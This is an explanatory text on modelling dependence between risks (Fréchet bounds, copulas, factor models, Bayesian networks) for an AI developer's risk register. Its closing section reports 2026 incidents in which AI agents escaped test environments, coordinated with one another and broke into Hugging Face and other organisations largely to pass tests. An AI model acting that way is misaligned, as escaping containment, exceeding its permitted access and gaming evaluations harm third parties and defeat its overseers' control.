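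### Bounds when nothing is known about dependence

An analyst who knows the separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ, but nothing about how the risks are connected, can still put limits on both answers. The limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The chance that at least one event happens can't be lower than the chance of the most likely event or higher than the sum of the events' chances. The chance that all of them happen can't be higher than that of the least likely one. It also has a lower bound, because the chance that at least one event doesn't happen can't be higher than the sum of their chances of not happening. A NASA project with a 70% chance of meeting its budget and a 70% chance of meeting its deadline therefore has at least a 40% chance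 of meeting both (0.7 + 0.7 − 1).

For the 20-risk register, the chance of at least one risk occurring is between 10% and 100%, and the chance of all 20 occurring is between 0% and 10%. These ranges are too wide to be of much use, but they can't be narrowed without further information. The chance of at least one is 10% if all the risks always occur together. It is 100% if, for example, the risks form ten pairs and exactly one pair occurs each year. The programme then loses exactly $100 million every year, so its total has no spread.

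The bounds are more informative for rare events. If 20 catastrophes each have a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one is between 0.1% and 2%. Assuming independence gives 1.98%, which could be far too high but only slightly too low. The chance that all 20 happen is between zero and 0.1%, and assuming independence gives 1 in 10⁶⁰, which is practically zero.

### When all the risks rise together

Comonotonicity is the opposite extreme from independence. It means that all the losses are rising functions of one random quantity, so if one risk is at its P95, all the others are too. Vose Software gives the example of a railway company that has to buy 127,000 wooden sleepers, the beams under the rails. A sleeper could cost anywhere from $22.10 to $33.40, with $22.70 the most likely price. If the company buys all the timber at once, every sleeper costs the same, and the standard deviation of the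 total bill is about $218,000. A simulation that drew a separate price for each sleeper would put it at about $600. An AI developer that orders tens of thousands of chips at one price would be in the same position.

At high confidence levels, the sum of the separate quantiles is often an upper bound on the quantile of the total, but not always. Many people treat it as a worst case because quantiles add exactly under comonotonicity. Shaw and colleagues do so when they describe how insurers calculate economic capital, the money a company needs to survive its losses at a chosen confidence level, often 99.5% over one year. They write that adding up the separate amounts gives an upper bound.

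The register is a counterexample, because its P80s add up to zero but the P80 of the total is $150 million if the risks are independent. If they are comonotonic, all 20 occur in the same 10% of years, and the P80 of the total is zero. Independence therefore gives a higher total than perfect dependence at the P80, but a lower one at the P95, where the total is $200 million for independent risks and $1 billion for comonotonic ones.

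Some patterns are worse than either. Suppose that in 22.2% of years exactly nine of the 20 risks occur, a different random nine each time, and that in all other years none do. Each risk still has a 10% chance of occurring, but the P80 of the total is now $450 million, the highest that any form of dependence can produce. For many identically distributed risks, *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) approximates this worst case as the number of risks times the average loss of a single risk beyond the chosen quantile. Here a single risk loses $25 million on average in the worst fifth of cases, so the approximation gives $500 million. The paper warns analysts to be careful about the "diversification benefits" they commonly claim.

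These exceptions are unavoidable. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) proves that, for losses that can't fall below zero, the sum of the separate quantiles is an upper bound on the pooled quantile at every confidence level only if the losses are comonotonic. If pooling the risks lowers the quantile at one level, it must therefore raise it at another. The South African company appeared to save 7.9% at the P80, so if none of its listed risks could save it money, its pooled total must exceed the sum of the separate figures at some other level, most likely a low one.

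This matters for rare, severe risks because it can happen at the levels that regulators choose. If 20 independent catastrophes each have a 0.4% chance of happening in a year, the 99.5% quantile of each one's cost is zero, so adding these quantiles gives a reserve of zero. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.7%, and the 99.5% quantile of the total is the cost of one catastrophe.

### When it is reasonable to assume independence

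The best argument for assuming independence is that the alternatives need numbers few developers have. A full joint distribution for 20 yes-or-no risks takes 1,048,575 probabilities. A table of correlations takes only 190, but few AI developers have enough history to estimate even one of them well. An analyst who makes them up may be further from the truth than one who sets them all to zero. Assuming independence also keeps the model simple, which makes mistakes easier to find. Shaw and colleagues say this of simple models in general, because more people can check them, but add that a model can be too simple to capture risks that become extreme together. If the risks are only weakly linked, ignoring the links should do little damage.

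The case for assuming independence is convincing for some purposes. The mean of the total is correct however the risks depend on each other. When several catastrophes are each rare, independence also gives almost the highest possible chance that at least one occurs, so it is a cautious assumption for that estimate.

The argument about weak links is less reliable, because the links must be weaker when there are more risks. If n risks of equal variance all have the same correlation r with each other, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. With 20 risks and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation calculated under independence is only about 8% too low, which would change few decisions. With 1,063 risks, as in the South African registers, the same correlation would make the true standard deviation 3.4 times the calculated one. Assuming independence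 gives roughly the right spread only if (n − 1)r is well below 1, and large registers rarely contain evidence that the correlations are that small.

Even that condition doesn't protect the upper quantiles. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) proves that losses can have a correlation arbitrarily close to zero, look independent up to some threshold, and move in perfect step beyond it. Its example is a bank with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year. With probability 1 in 1,000 they all default at once, and otherwise they default independently. No two borrowers' defaults have a correlation above 0.1, yet including the years when everyone defaults raises the 99.9% quantile from 20 defaults to 1,000.

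The same is true on a smaller scale in the 20-risk register, where the shared cause gives every pair of risks a correlation of about 0.18. The correlations, mean and standard deviation would be exactly the same if all 20 risks occurred together in about 1.9% of years and independently, with a chance of 8.2% each, in the rest. But the P95 would fall from $450 million to $200 million, and the P99 would rise from $550 million to $1 billion.

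Past data do little to rule out such a mechanism. The bank in the example has a 97% chance of going 30 years without a collapse, and its records would then look like those of a bank with independent borrowers. An AI developer has a much shorter history, so to defend independence in the upper tail, its analysts would need to understand how each risk arises and to have looked for any single failure that could trigger many of them. According to Shaw and colleagues, European insurance supervisors similarly advised that insurers claiming a benefit from diversification should support it with statistics, expert judgement about causes, or both, and make sure that it holds in extreme scenarios as well as on average.

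## Ways to build dependence into a simulation

Correlation matrices and copulas describe how losses move together, but not why. Shared-factor models and Bayesian networks represent some of the causes, and time-stepped simulations also represent the order of events.

### Correlation matrices and reordered draws

The most common method is to choose a correlation for every pair of risks and generate random draws that have those correlations. For 20 risks, this requires 190 correlations. Where there are no data, experts often rate each correlation as "low", "medium" or "high". Shaw and colleagues count 0.3 to 0.5 as medium.

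Estimates from data can be just as unreliable. In the 20 years to 2007, the yield on ten-year UK government bonds had a correlation of −0.59 with the extra yield on top-rated company bonds. In the last five of those years the correlation was +0.72, but that figure is based on only five annual observations. Mildenhall (2006), in *Correlation and Aggregate Loss Distributions With An Emphasis On The Iman-Conover Method*, warns actuaries that a 200-by-200 correlation table estimated from data would be more noise than signal.

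The correlations must also be consistent with one another. Druker (2008), in *A Non-Simulation Based Method for Inducing Pearson’s Correlation Between Input Random Variables*, gives an example from cost estimating for a US Navy ship. An expert believes that costs A and B have a correlation of 0.8, that B and C also have 0.8, and that A and C have 0.1. Each number is plausible, but no three quantities can have all of them. If each cost has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of 2A − 3B + 2C comes to

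4 + 9 + 4 + 2 × (−6 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) = −1.4

and a variance can't be negative. A matrix that never gives a negative variance, whatever the weights, is positive semidefinite. With two correlations of 0.8, the third has to be at least 0.28.

Software can repair an inconsistent matrix by replacing it with a nearby consistent one. Druker's program lowered the two 0.8s to 0.75 and raised the 0.1 to 0.13. An expert who was sure about the 0.8s might have preferred to keep them and raise the 0.1 to 0.28. Shaw and colleagues warn that such repairs can change the correlations a great deal, and that no one can know in advance whether the changes will be sensible. It is better to show the experts the contradiction and ask which number they would change.

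Once the matrix is consistent, many analysts use the Iman-Conover method, which the simulation package @Risk also uses. It works like this:

1. Draw all the values for each risk separately, with one column per risk and one row per run.
2. Build a reference table of the same size from normally distributed numbers that have the chosen correlations.
3. Reorder each risk's column so that its values have the same ranking as the matching column of the reference table. If the reference table has its largest number for legal costs in row 7, the largest simulated legal cost moves to row 7.
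4. Add up each row to get the simulated totals.

The method only changes which values occur together, so every risk keeps its own distribution. The resulting correlations only approximate their targets, because the method reproduces the correlation between ranks rather than between values. In Mildenhall's example, with four risks and only 20 runs, a target correlation of 0.8 came out as 0.85 and a target of 0.4 as 0.26. With thousands of runs, the correlations are usually close to their targets.

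Correlations are an awkward language for events that either happen or don't. If two events have probabilities p₁ and p₂, Druker shows that their correlation can't exceed

(min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a breach has a 10% chance and a delay has a 20% chance, their correlation is only 0.67 even when every breach causes a delay. If the breach has a 1% chance, the maximum falls to 0.20. An expert who gives a correlation of 0.2 to mean a weak link could therefore be describing a breach that always causes a delay. It is easier to ask how likely a delay would be after a breach than to ask for a correlation.

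Two pairs of risks can also have the same correlation but differ in whether they become extreme together. In practice, the reference table determines this, often without the analyst noticing. Filling the table with normally distributed numbers produces different results from using other distributions, which Mildenhall also discusses.

### Copulas

A copula makes that choice explicit. It is a joint distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, each of which is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Sklar's theorem, after the mathematician Abe Sklar, states that every joint distribution F can be written as

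F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where F₁ to Fₙ are the marginal distributions and C is a copula. The analyst can therefore choose the shape of each risk first and the dependence afterwards. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. For yes-or-no risks many copulas fit equally well, so even perfect knowledge of how often the events coincide would not identify the copula.

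The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the multivariate bell curve. For two risks, the computer draws two independent standard normal numbers, ε₁ and ε₂, and sets

Z₁ = ε₁

Z₂ = ρε₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε₂

so that Z₁ and Z₂ have correlation ρ. It converts each Z into its percentile, a number U between 0 and 1, and looks up that quantile of the risk's own distribution. A risk with a 10% chance occurs when its U is above 0.9. With ρ = 0.5, two such risks both occur in 3.2% of runs, compared with 1% under independence. The events themselves then have a correlation of only 0.25, so an analyst who estimated 0.5 from records of past events and typed it in as ρ would understate the dependence.

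The Student t copula adds one step to the Gaussian copula. The computer divides all the Zs by √(W/ν), where W is the sum of ν squared standard normal draws and ν is called the degrees of freedom. It then converts the results into percentiles of a t distribution instead of a normal one. All the risks share the same W, so when W is small, every Z in the run moves further from zero and several risks can become extreme at once. As ν grows, W/ν settles near 1 and the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

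The usual measure of this effect is tail dependence, the limiting probability that one risk is extreme given that another is:

λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(U₂ > u given U₁ > u)

For a Gaussian copula λ is zero whenever ρ is below 1. For a t copula, as given by Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, it is

λ = 2 × P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

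where T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is 1.29, T exceeds it with probability 12.7%, and λ is about 0.25. The two copulas differ long before the limit:

| If one risk is above its | Chance that the other is too, if independent | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | t copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P90 | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| P95 | 5% | 24% | 34% |
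| P99 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| P99.9 | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Extreme losses can be dependent even when tail dependence is zero, as it is in the Gaussian copula. At the P99.9, the Gaussian copula makes a second extreme loss about 50 times as likely as it would be if losses were independent. The t copula makes it nearly five times as likely as the Gaussian copula does.

Shaw and colleagues compared the Gaussian and t copulas for an invented insurer with ten equal risks and a correlation of 0.25 between each pair. They measured capital as the amount by which the total loss at a given level exceeds the average loss. Capital under the t copula with two degrees of freedom was 19% lower than under the Gaussian at the P75, but 32% higher at the P99.5 and 67% higher at the P99.95. The last figure is rough, because only about 12 of their 25,000 runs lay beyond that level. As with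 the shared cause in the 20-risk register, stronger dependence in the tail lowers some of the middle quantiles.

The t copula has its own limitations. It makes very good outcomes coincide as often as very bad ones, and it uses the same ν for every pair of risks. It also can't represent independence, since λ is still about 0.08 when ρ = 0 and ν = 4. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) develops skewed and grouped versions that allow more variety but need more parameters.

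Vine copulas build the joint distribution from pairs of risks. For three risks, the analyst chooses one copula for risks 1 and 2, another for 2 and 3, and a third for 1 and 3 once risk 2 is known. The computer draws risk 2 first, then risk 1 given risk 2, then risk 3 given both. Each pair can have its own strength and type of tail dependence, and the result is always a valid joint distribution, so the analyst never has to repair a matrix. But 20 risks still need 190 pair copulas, most of them conditional on other risks, and nobody has much intuition about how a lawsuit and a chip shortage are related once 15 other losses are known. The analyst also has to choose how to arrange the pairs, and Shaw and colleagues count 240 possible arrangements for just five risks.

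### Why ordinary data rarely settle the choice

Suppose an analyst has 20 years of monthly data on two losses. With ρ = 0.5, both losses should exceed their P95s in about 2.9 of the 240 months under the Gaussian copula and 4.1 under the t copula with ν = 4. For the P99s, the expected counts are 0.3 and 0.7, so the analyst will probably see no month in which both losses exceed their P99s, whichever copula is right. The difference between the expected counts at the P99 would reach twice the standard deviation of the Gaussian count only after about 170 years of data.

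Tests that use all the data need fewer observations than tests that use only the extremes, but they mostly compare how the copulas fit outside the extremes. Malevergne and Sornette tested pairs drawn from six currencies, six metals and 22 large American stocks. The Gaussian copula was compatible with most pairs of currencies and stocks, though not with the metals. But a t copula with enough degrees of freedom was also compatible with those currency and stock pairs. They calculated that, for highly correlated assets, the Gaussian copula could miss tail dependence as large as 0.6.

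Markets produce prices every day, but a developer that has suffered one serious breach and no major court defeat has no data from which to estimate ν. Any value it uses is a judgement about whether some shared condition could make everything go wrong at once, and it would be more honest to describe that condition.

### The Gaussian copula before 2008

The best-known failure of a dependence model involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds. The issuer divides a CDO into slices called tranches. Defaults in the pool hit the lowest tranche first. The top tranche loses money only if many borrowers default, so its safety depends on how likely borrowers are to default together.

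In the simplest version of the Gaussian copula model, associated with the mathematician David X. Li, each borrower i gets a number

Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

where M stands for the state of the economy and εᵢ for the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if Zᵢ falls below a threshold that the analyst sets to give the right default probability. One correlation, ρ, then describes the whole pool, however many thousands of loans it contains.

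In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) described this formula as the one that "killed Wall Street". He argued that it made complicated risks look manageable and that its users largely ignored warnings about its limits. Critics objected mainly to its lack of tail dependence. Others replied that the inputs were wrong. Much of the data on risky American mortgages came from years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could sell or refinance, so the default rates and correlation used as inputs were probably too low for a nationwide fall in prices.

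An invented pool shows how much each error could matter. It has a very large number of equal loans, and the top tranche loses money if more than 20% of them default:

| Model | Default probability | ρ | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Gaussian copula, higher correlation | 5% | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| t copula, ν = 4 | 5% | 0.1 | 5.4% |
| Gaussian copula, higher default rate | 10% | 0.1 | 6.3% |
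| Gaussian copula, both inputs higher | 10% | 0.3 | 14.6% |

Changing the copula raises the risk about 14-fold, but doubling the default rate raises it 17-fold. The critics were right that the choice of formula could hide a large danger, but someone using more pessimistic inputs would have seen it even with the Gaussian copula. Switching to a t copula would have required picking a value of ν that couldn't be estimated from the data.

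Neither explanation shows why banks kept using a model whose faults were familiar. For *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) interviewed modellers at banks and other firms, including eight before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were negative. They had good reason to be, because if the model were correct, a single correlation should have reproduced the market prices of all the tranches of a CDO, but the top tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. Some of that gap may have had little to do with defaults. One interviewee explained that investors wouldn't bother with the paperwork for the tiny return that was fair according to the model.

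The modellers kept the model because so much of the business depended on it. Traders at different banks used it to communicate about prices, and risk controllers used it to check whether a trade was properly hedged. It also affected pay, because a trader could be credited with a deal's expected future profit on the first day, and this was harder with a model that the bank's accountants didn't recognise. Better alternatives appeared later in the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant, that had adopted one. O'Neil (2012), in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, praised their paper for drawing attention to the pressures on modellers inside banks.

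Incentives seem to be the strongest of the three explanations for why people kept using the model, though they don't make the formula any less flawed. An AI developer whose launch dates or bonuses depend on a simulated total would face similar pressure to keep an assumed correlation that gives a convenient result.

### Explicit shared factors

The shared factor in the CDO model, M, is an abstract number that nobody can observe directly. An analyst can replace it with a named condition, such as a chip shortage or a flaw in a security system that several teams use. As with the hospital's population, the computer draws the condition first and then each risk given that condition. The risks have no further dependence unless the analyst adds more factors.

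With one factor and 20 risks, the analyst has to estimate how likely the condition is and how it affects each risk. For a yes-or-no condition, that takes 41 numbers, one for the condition and two for each risk (with and without the condition). The resulting correlations are always consistent with each other. These estimates are also easier to make than direct estimates of correlation, because a security team may have a view on how likely a breach is during a rushed release, but probably not on the correlation between breaches and lawsuits.

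A named cause also lets the analyst test a remedy. In the 20-risk register with a shared cause, 15% of years were bad, and each risk had a 40% chance of occurring in a bad year. Suppose a safety measure halves the share of bad years to 7.5% and leaves everything else unchanged. The mean loss falls from $100 million to $74 million and the P95 from $450 million to $350 million. The analyst can't run this test with a correlation matrix, because it doesn't distinguish the cause from its effects.

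Factor models leave out any dependence the analyst didn't build in, such as one risk directly triggering another. A single linear factor like M also can't represent two risks that each rise with a third but move in opposite directions from each other. And a relationship that holds in ordinary years may break down in a crisis. Shaw and colleagues give the example of an insurer that can easily raise its premiums in line with 2% inflation but may not be able to do so with 20%.

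### Bayesian networks

When some risks trigger others, a Bayesian network can represent the chain. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table or formula that gives the probabilities of each variable for every combination of the variables that point to it. Suppose that a security breach has a 10% chance. Serious misuse has a 40% chance after a breach and a 5% chance otherwise. A long delay has a 60% chance if both have happened, 30% if only one has, and 10% if neither has. The computer follows the arrows, drawing the breach first, then the misuse, then the delay. The joint probability is the product of the entries it uses:

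P(breach, misuse, delay) = P(breach) × P(misuse given breach) × P(delay given breach and misuse)

The chance of a breach, misuse and a long delay all occurring is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4%. The overall chance of misuse is 8.5% and that of a long delay is 14.1%, so treating the three events as independent would give 0.12%, a twentieth of the true figure. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If a long delay occurs and nobody yet knows why, the probability that there was a breach rises from 10% to 30%.

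This small network needs seven numbers, the same number as a full joint distribution of three yes-or-no variables. But with 20 such variables, if none has more than three arrows pointing to it, the tables contain at most 143 probabilities, compared with 1,048,575 for the full joint distribution. A variable with ten arrows pointing to it, however, would need 1,024 probabilities on its own, so analysts often replace a large table with a simple formula.

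The saving depends on the missing arrows, each of which is an assumption. If the diagram doesn't connect misuse to lawsuits, either directly or through other variables or shared causes, misuse can't affect the simulated legal costs. The arrows also have to represent causes if the analyst wants to know what a safety measure would change. A network that only reproduces past patterns can predict well and still misestimate the measure's effect.

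A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. Suppose a delay makes a breach more likely, because a team that is behind schedule skips security checks, and a breach makes a delay more likely, because the team has to stop and investigate. An analyst might write down these probabilities:

- A breach has a 50% chance with a delay and a 10% chance without one.
- A delay has a 60% chance with a breach and a 20% chance without one.

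The computer now cannot start, because it needs the delay to draw the breach and the breach to draw the delay. Multiplying the table entries, as in an ordinary network, gives 0.30 for both events, 0.04 for only a breach, 0.10 for only a delay and 0.72 for neither. These add up to 1.16, so they are not probabilities. Dividing them all by 1.16 makes them add up to 1, but then the chance of a breach given a delay is 75% instead of the stated 50%. No joint distribution fits all four statements. In any joint distribution of two events, a delay multiplies the odds of a breach by the same factor as a breach multiplies the odds of a delay, but the first pair of statements implies a factor of nine and the second a factor of six.

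### Time steps for feedback

The contradiction disappears once the events have dates. A delay in March makes a breach in April more likely, and a breach in April makes a further delay in May more likely. If the analyst gives each risk a separate variable for each month and draws arrows only from one month to the next, the diagram has no loops. The computer starts from today's known position, samples next month's events, uses them to set the probabilities for the month after, and continues to the end of the period.

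Feedback mainly lengthens the tail. Suppose each breach has a 50% chance of causing a delay the next month, each delay has a 50% chance of causing a breach the next month, and other events are rare. A chain that starts with a breach then contains two events on average, but one in eight contains at least four. A one-year model in which breaches can cause delays, but delays can't cause breaches, would limit every chain to two events.

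Shaw and colleagues note that models of insurers often have this fault, typically letting risk A affect risk B within the year but not letting B then affect A. European insurance supervisors described how two risks can reinforce each other in a financial crisis. A fall in share prices signals a recession, which makes lenders more cautious and raises borrowing costs, and this pushes share prices down further. A correlation estimated from a past crisis includes the effect of such a spiral, but it can't show how a longer one would develop or what would interrupt it.

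Time steps require more numbers. With 20 risks, any event this month could affect any event next month, including a repeat of itself, which makes 400 possible arrows instead of 190 pairs. Few organisations have the monthly records to estimate even a small share of these, so the analyst has to leave most of them out. Monthly steps also delay fast reactions. If a rival would respond to a release within three days, the simulation can't show the response until the next month.

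Adding feedback can also count the same risk twice. An expert who gave a breach a 10% chance for the year may have already allowed for breaches that follow delays. If the analyst converts this into a monthly chance of about 0.9% and then adds feedback, the simulated yearly chance will be higher than 10%. The analyst needs to ask whether the expert's estimate included those breaches and, if it did, lower the starting probability.

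### When dependence cannot be estimated

For much of an AI developer's register, the evidence won't support any of these methods well enough to give a single answer. The analyst can still vary the dependence over a stated range and show how the total changes. In the 20-risk register, suppose that 15% of years are bad but nobody knows how bad. The next table varies the chance of each risk in a bad year and adjusts ordinary years so that every risk keeps its overall chance of 10%:

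| Chance of each risk in a bad year | P80 of the total | P95 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | $150 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| 20% | $150 million | $250 million | $350 million |
| 40% | $150 million | $450 million | $550 million |
| 60% | $50 million | $650 million | $750 million |

A reserve of $250 million covers the P95 in the first two rows but not in the last two, so a manager who chooses it needs a reason to think that bad years are only mildly bad. A reserve of $150 million covers the P80 in all four rows, so a manager who only needs to cover the P80 does not have to resolve the disagreement about dependence.

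Raising all the correlations by a fixed amount is a less reliable stress test. Shaw and colleagues calculated the correlation a simpler formula would need to match their insurer's capital from the t copula with two degrees of freedom. It was 0.15 at the P75, 0.38 at the P99.5 and 0.57 at the P99.95, although the copula's own correlation was 0.25 throughout. A correlation that looks cautious at one level can therefore be too low at another. It is safer to vary the type of dependence too, for example by running both a Gaussian and a t copula and then adding a rare event that triggers many risks at once.

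The second option is to compute bounds that hold under any form of dependence. The Fréchet bounds limit the probability that events happen together, but a reserve depends on a quantile of the sum, which has its own bounds. For the 20-risk register, the patterns already described give bounds of zero and $450 million for the P80, and $100 million and $1 billion for the P95.

For registers with varied costs, analysts can use the rearrangement algorithm to approximate the highest value a quantile of the total cost could take. To find the worst P95, the algorithm puts the most expensive 5% of outcomes for each risk in a separate column. It then reorders each column so that its largest values sit beside the smallest sums of the other columns, and repeats this until the order stops changing. This evens out the row totals, and the smallest of them approximates the worst P95. Like the Iman-Conover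 method, the algorithm only reorders values, but it looks for the most damaging order rather than one that matches a chosen correlation.

Bounds this wide are rarely a sensible basis for a reserve, because they allow patterns that nobody believes in. Partial knowledge can narrow the bounds. Suppose the analyst can show that the 20 risks fall into four independent groups of five, such as security, supply, law and staffing. If all five risks in a group always occur together, the P95 is $500 million, half the upper limit for the whole register. To use that figure, the analyst would have to defend the claim that no single event could affect two of the groups.

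## Shared causes and chains of events in frontier AI development

The events of 2026 show why an analyst can't treat the risks of one AI programme as independent. Products share a model, dangerous abilities improve together, projects use the same computers, staff and outside evaluators, and one accident can set off others. Jackson and colleagues note that simple models of cyber risk often treat their variables as independent or weakly correlated, including some that use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a common way of preparing inputs for a Monte Carlo simulation. Assuming little or no correlation is a poor starting point for an AI developer, although some links that seem obvious from the news turn out to be weak.

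### One model under many products

In September 2026 OpenAI added a line of always-on agents, called dots, to its products. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.) According to OpenAI's safety documentation (2026), dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company had begun releasing earlier that month. If Astra has a flaw that makes it exceed its instructions, dots will probably have it too.

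Suppose a developer sells five products built on one model. In a given year, there is a 3% chance that a flaw in the model takes all five off the market. Otherwise, each product has a separate 1% chance of failing, so its total chance of being unavailable is about 4%. An analyst who entered these as five independent 4% risks would put the chance of losing all five at about 1 in 10 million instead of 3%, and the chance of losing at least one at 18% instead of 8%.

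A register can also list the effects of a single flaw as separate risks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI at first understood this mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* instead attributes the attack to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways nobody intended. OpenAI now regards security incidents as one of several results of misalignment. A register might list break-ins at other companies, failed safety tests and a cancelled release as separate risks, though one badly trained model could cause all three.

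Analysts' errors about these products are also likely to be connected, because anyone who underestimates the model's abilities will probably underestimate the risk of every product that runs on it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the prompt, connected tools and surrounding software.

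### Capabilities that rise together

In early August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's tests showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. By 1 September, the company believed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

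Better coding therefore increased several risks. A thief or a malicious customer could do more damage with the model, and an accident during testing became more dangerous. Delays also became more likely, because OpenAI halted Astra work that did not meet its new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports growing evidence that other leading developers' models can also plan and carry out attacks, especially with lowered safeguards.

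Coding and hacking overlap so much that they very likely improve together. Astra's results are little evidence of whether other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, grow at the same pace. Greater capability should reduce some commercial risks, since a better model attracts customers and makes a revenue shortfall less likely. An analyst who uses capability as a shared factor should therefore estimate its effect on each risk separately and allow some effects to be negative.

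### Shared computing, staff and evaluators

Immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, but a significant number of those involving Astra were still paused in mid-August. Such a pause could delay a project by weeks even if the project's own model had caused no problem.

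The response also took people and computing power. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On a cluster that was already full, this would reduce the amount of work that could be run by about a sixth. A register that lists a security incident and a shortage of computing power as unrelated entries would not show that the first can contribute to the second.

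Good outside evaluators are scarce as well. After the attack, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, assessed how the models had behaved, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July. They also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in November, and that METR is due to carry out two of the assessments. If METR's methods missed a certain kind of problem, several of OpenAI's checks could miss it too.

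Restrictions on access could also cause all four assessors to miss the same problems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If staff discussed a problem only on Slack, all four might miss it. OpenAI responded that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

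#### One contractor, two companies

Evaluators can also link the risks of competing companies. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The testing company was reportedly Irregular, which was also running the test in which a Google model had a separate incident.

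If one faulty set-up caused both incidents, neither Meta nor Google could have found the cause in its own records. But when a contractor tests models for many developers, many of their accidents will happen in its tests even if it is no more careless than anyone else. If Irregular ran half of all such tests, for example, two unrelated incidents would have a one in four chance of both happening in its tests. A common cause is plausible, but Meta's explanation covers only its own incident. Establishing a common cause would take evidence that the same mistake, or at least the same faulty procedure, also led to Google's.

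An analyst who estimated the correlation between incidents from the dates companies reported them would overstate how closely the incidents were linked. By mid-August every major AI developer had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic found evidence of break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and some of the break-ins dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The reports came close together partly because one company's disclosure gave the others a reason to look for incidents of their own.

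Companies also have reasons to play down a danger they share. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

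### What led to what at OpenAI

The July attack began during tests of how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to find ways to pass the test. According to Fortune (2026), they also hacked four other services.

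OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they found ways to communicate and shared their discoveries. Nearly 700 of them took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Modelling the test runs as independent trials would have been badly wrong, because one agent's success made success more likely for the rest. Yet a Bayesian network drawn up in June would probably have had no arrow from one test run to another. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI systems can create paths to failure that standard diagrams of event sequences do not contain.

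The attack had consequences for months, but not everything that followed it was a consequence:

| Earlier event | Later event | Did the earlier event cause the later one? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI halts research work, then pauses some training for two weeks (July and August) | Yes, according to OpenAI, but Astra's hacking ability was a separate cause |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Senate inquiry (September) | Yes, the inquiry is about the attack |
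| Disclosure of the attack | Federal Trade Commission inquiry (public in September) | No, the inquiry reportedly began first |
| Restart of a large training run (28 August) | A research model gains limited internet access (about 20 September) | Unknown, one only followed the other |
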